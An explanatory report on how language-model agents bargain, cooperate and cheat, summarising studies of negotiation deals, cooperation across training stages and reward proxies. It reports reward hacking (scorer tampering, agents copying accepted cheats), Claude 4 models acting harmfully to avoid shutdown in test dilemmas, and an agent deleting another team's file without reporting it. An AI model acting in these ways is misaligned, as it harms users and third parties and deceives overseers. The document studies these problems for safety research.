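Current models don't necessarily accept bad deals. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups that all had to approve a plan. The representatives voted for all 37 offers that helped everyone. In all 83 cases where a group would have lost points from an offer, its representative voted against it.

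The problem was bad offers. Two of the four available plans helped everyone, but the representative making the offer chose one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, this rose to 31. A bonus for agreement might not have improved the offers, and could have made the losing groups' representatives accept bad ones.

In an earlier study that Ali describes, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, all at one group's expense. When everyone had to agree, only two passed, and both helped everyone. A developer who judged the voting rules only by the number of agreements would prefer majority rule.

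Negotiation tests such as *TERMS-Bench* (2026) have started to measure more than the deal rate. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also measures how much of the available gain each side captures. In that paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed deals quickly as a buyer but captured less of the gain. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then made concessions. It captured a large share of the gain and still had a high deal rate, so an agent can reach agreement without sacrificing its user's interests.

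### Cheating in current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

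| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models tested, the seven with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Frequent cheating is therefore not inevitable in advanced models. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so the results can't show whether the differences come from better rewards, additional safety training or something else.

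Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

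The habit carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a new task with an empty record of teammates' work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

In the evolutionary models, people imitate those who do well, but Vaid's agents often copied cheats that had failed. Removing the rewards for cheating may therefore not stop it from spreading. However, these experiments changed what agents saw rather than how developers had trained them, so they don't show that a model which learns to cheat during training will misbehave in other ways.

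### Which corrections carry over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how well the effects of safety training carry over to new situations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether flawed training had encouraged this, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and when the model had to act on its own, it seemed to fall back on patterns from its original training text, which included fiction about badly behaved AI. If they are right, a harmful tendency can arise without a flawed reward.

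Kutasov and colleagues then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The size of each set is given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Size | Harmful actions in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| The model avoids harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
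| A larger set with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differed most from the test because a person, not the model, faced the dilemma. They still worked as well as a set 28 times as large, and they produced the best overall result in a broader assessment of the model's behavior. In other experiments, documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of one kind of misconduct from 65 to 19 percent. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behavior.

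In one failed attempt, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with a flawed proxy, a preference model that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. This worked even worse than having a language model remove the harmful examples, apparently because the preference model evaluated these situations poorly.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating. Developers would still have to make the rewards consistent with the principles they want the model to follow.

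### Does reward training make models less cooperative?

Researchers could test directly whether flawed rewards help models cooperate by training matched models on accurate and flawed rewards and comparing how they play social dilemmas. No one seems to have published such an experiment. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares seven families of small open models at three stages: after the original training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds.

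In one dilemma, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to help the other two. The table shows how often models helped when they could see 40 rounds. The last column shows how much average cooperation across six of the dilemmas changed when models could see 40 rounds instead of 2.

| Stage of training | Total benefit 2.4 times the cost | Total benefit 1.1 times the cost | Effect of a longer history |
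|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 54.3% | 54.3% | −1.2 points |
| Example answers | 15.9% | 13.4% | −8.1 points |
| Preferences or rewards | 11.7% | 8.7% | −10.9 points |

Most of the change came before any training on preferences or rewards. That training had a further effect on how models responded to a longer history, but this effect could be due to chance. The original models also may not have been generous. They helped about half the time whatever the benefit, which suggests that the payoffs had little effect on their choices.

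The effect of the last stage of training depended on how Liu and colleagues measured cooperation. In single decisions about whether to contribute to a common fund, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 points more often than models trained only on example answers. In repeated play with a long history, they contributed 0.8 points less often. A developer who tested only single decisions could wrongly conclude that this training had made the models more cooperative in general.

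Reasoning models provide indirect evidence, because developers train them largely on rewards for correct answers. In Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16. In mixed groups that shared a common fund, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But after ten rounds, groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

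In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when groups of seven could also reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens and earned 46.8 per round. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and earned 39.8, slightly less than the 40 each player would earn if nobody contributed.

These differences may come from the reasoning itself rather than the rewards used in training. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through 15 reasoning steps, its contribution rate in a one-shot game fell from 96 to 33 percent without any new training. But reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas when it reasoned at length. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

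### Where the analogy breaks down

In the evolutionary models, a distortion lasts only if people who have it get real payoffs at least as high as everyone else's. Training selects for high proxy reward instead, so a bonus for agreement can persist even if it leaves users worse off. Users may eventually abandon a bad agent, but only if they notice that it has harmed them.

Developers can test several proxy rewards and keep the one that leads to the best results at the actual task, as Urgun and Gungor did with reward programs. In one task, two agents had to collect food that neither could lift alone. The hand-designed program rewarded each agent for approaching the food nearest to it, even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together. Such moves received an average reward of 0.056, compared with 0.031 for progress toward a shared target. The selected program changed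 these averages to −0.010 and 0.086, and the share of episodes in which the pair collected all the food rose from 43 to 75 percent. This selection worked because the real goal was easy to score, but developers have no such score for most of what users want from a language model.

A useful distortion also usually has to be visible, so that others can adjust to it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and scores on tests of ability did not predict it. It also changed between versions, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models.

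A partner who knows only who made a model, or how an older version behaved, can therefore easily misjudge it. Repeated play would reveal more, but that doesn't always help the user. Others have a reason to cooperate if they discover that an agent will cooperate only with cooperators, but discovering that it values any agreement at 3 gives them a reason to demand more.

In the simplest evolutionary models, the player who misperceives payoffs also bears the consequences. But a language model doesn't bear its user's losses, and the developer who chose the reward may not either. A company that supplied agents to both sides might prefer to give them all the agreement bonus, even though each user would rather have an accurate agent.

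Outsiders can lose too, as customers do when sellers collude. In one Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

A distortion that helps in one game may do harm in another. The agreement bonus is worth 3 whatever the stakes. It can lead the agent to accept a loss of 2 in an agreement that helps both users over time. But in talks where neither user can lose more than 1, it makes the agent accept everything, and when a bad deal would mean a loss of 50, it makes almost no difference. Homo moralis avoids this problem because both parts of its perceived payoff grow with the stakes.

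Training models on narrow tasks can also cause misbehavior in unrelated areas, according to research Affonso cites. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, however, training on dilemmas similar to the test improved behavior on the test but not in separate audits. Developers therefore can't assume that a habit will stay within the situations where it was learned, or that a correction will carry over to new ones.

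### Restraint as a side effect

Some imprecise training signals may still make models more cooperative. Liu and colleagues followed one model through seven stages of training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following instructions raised its average cooperation, both in single decisions and in repeated play. But longer histories still reduced its cooperation more than they had right after pretraining. This is only one model, but it shows cooperation can increase when developers reward something else.

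Affonso also found cooperation that is hard to explain by self-interest. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57 percent of the time in the final round, when its partner could no longer reward or punish it. With Affonso's payoffs (again 5, 3, 1 and 0), two players who independently cooperated at that rate would average about 2.4 each in that round, while two defectors would get 1 each.

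But Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for much of the game and always defected in the last round. In that round, a player who cooperates 57 percent of the time would average about 0.4 against Gemini, which would average about 3.3. Claude may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may just not have worked out that defecting would be safe. If Anthropic wants Claude to treat others fairly even when this leaves its user worse off, then Claude's cooperation distorts the user's payoffs but not Anthropic's.

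When models from different companies divided money, the share they demanded ranged from 32 to 51 percent and did not depend on how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. At least in these games, a model could cooperate in a social dilemma without giving away its user's share in a negotiation.
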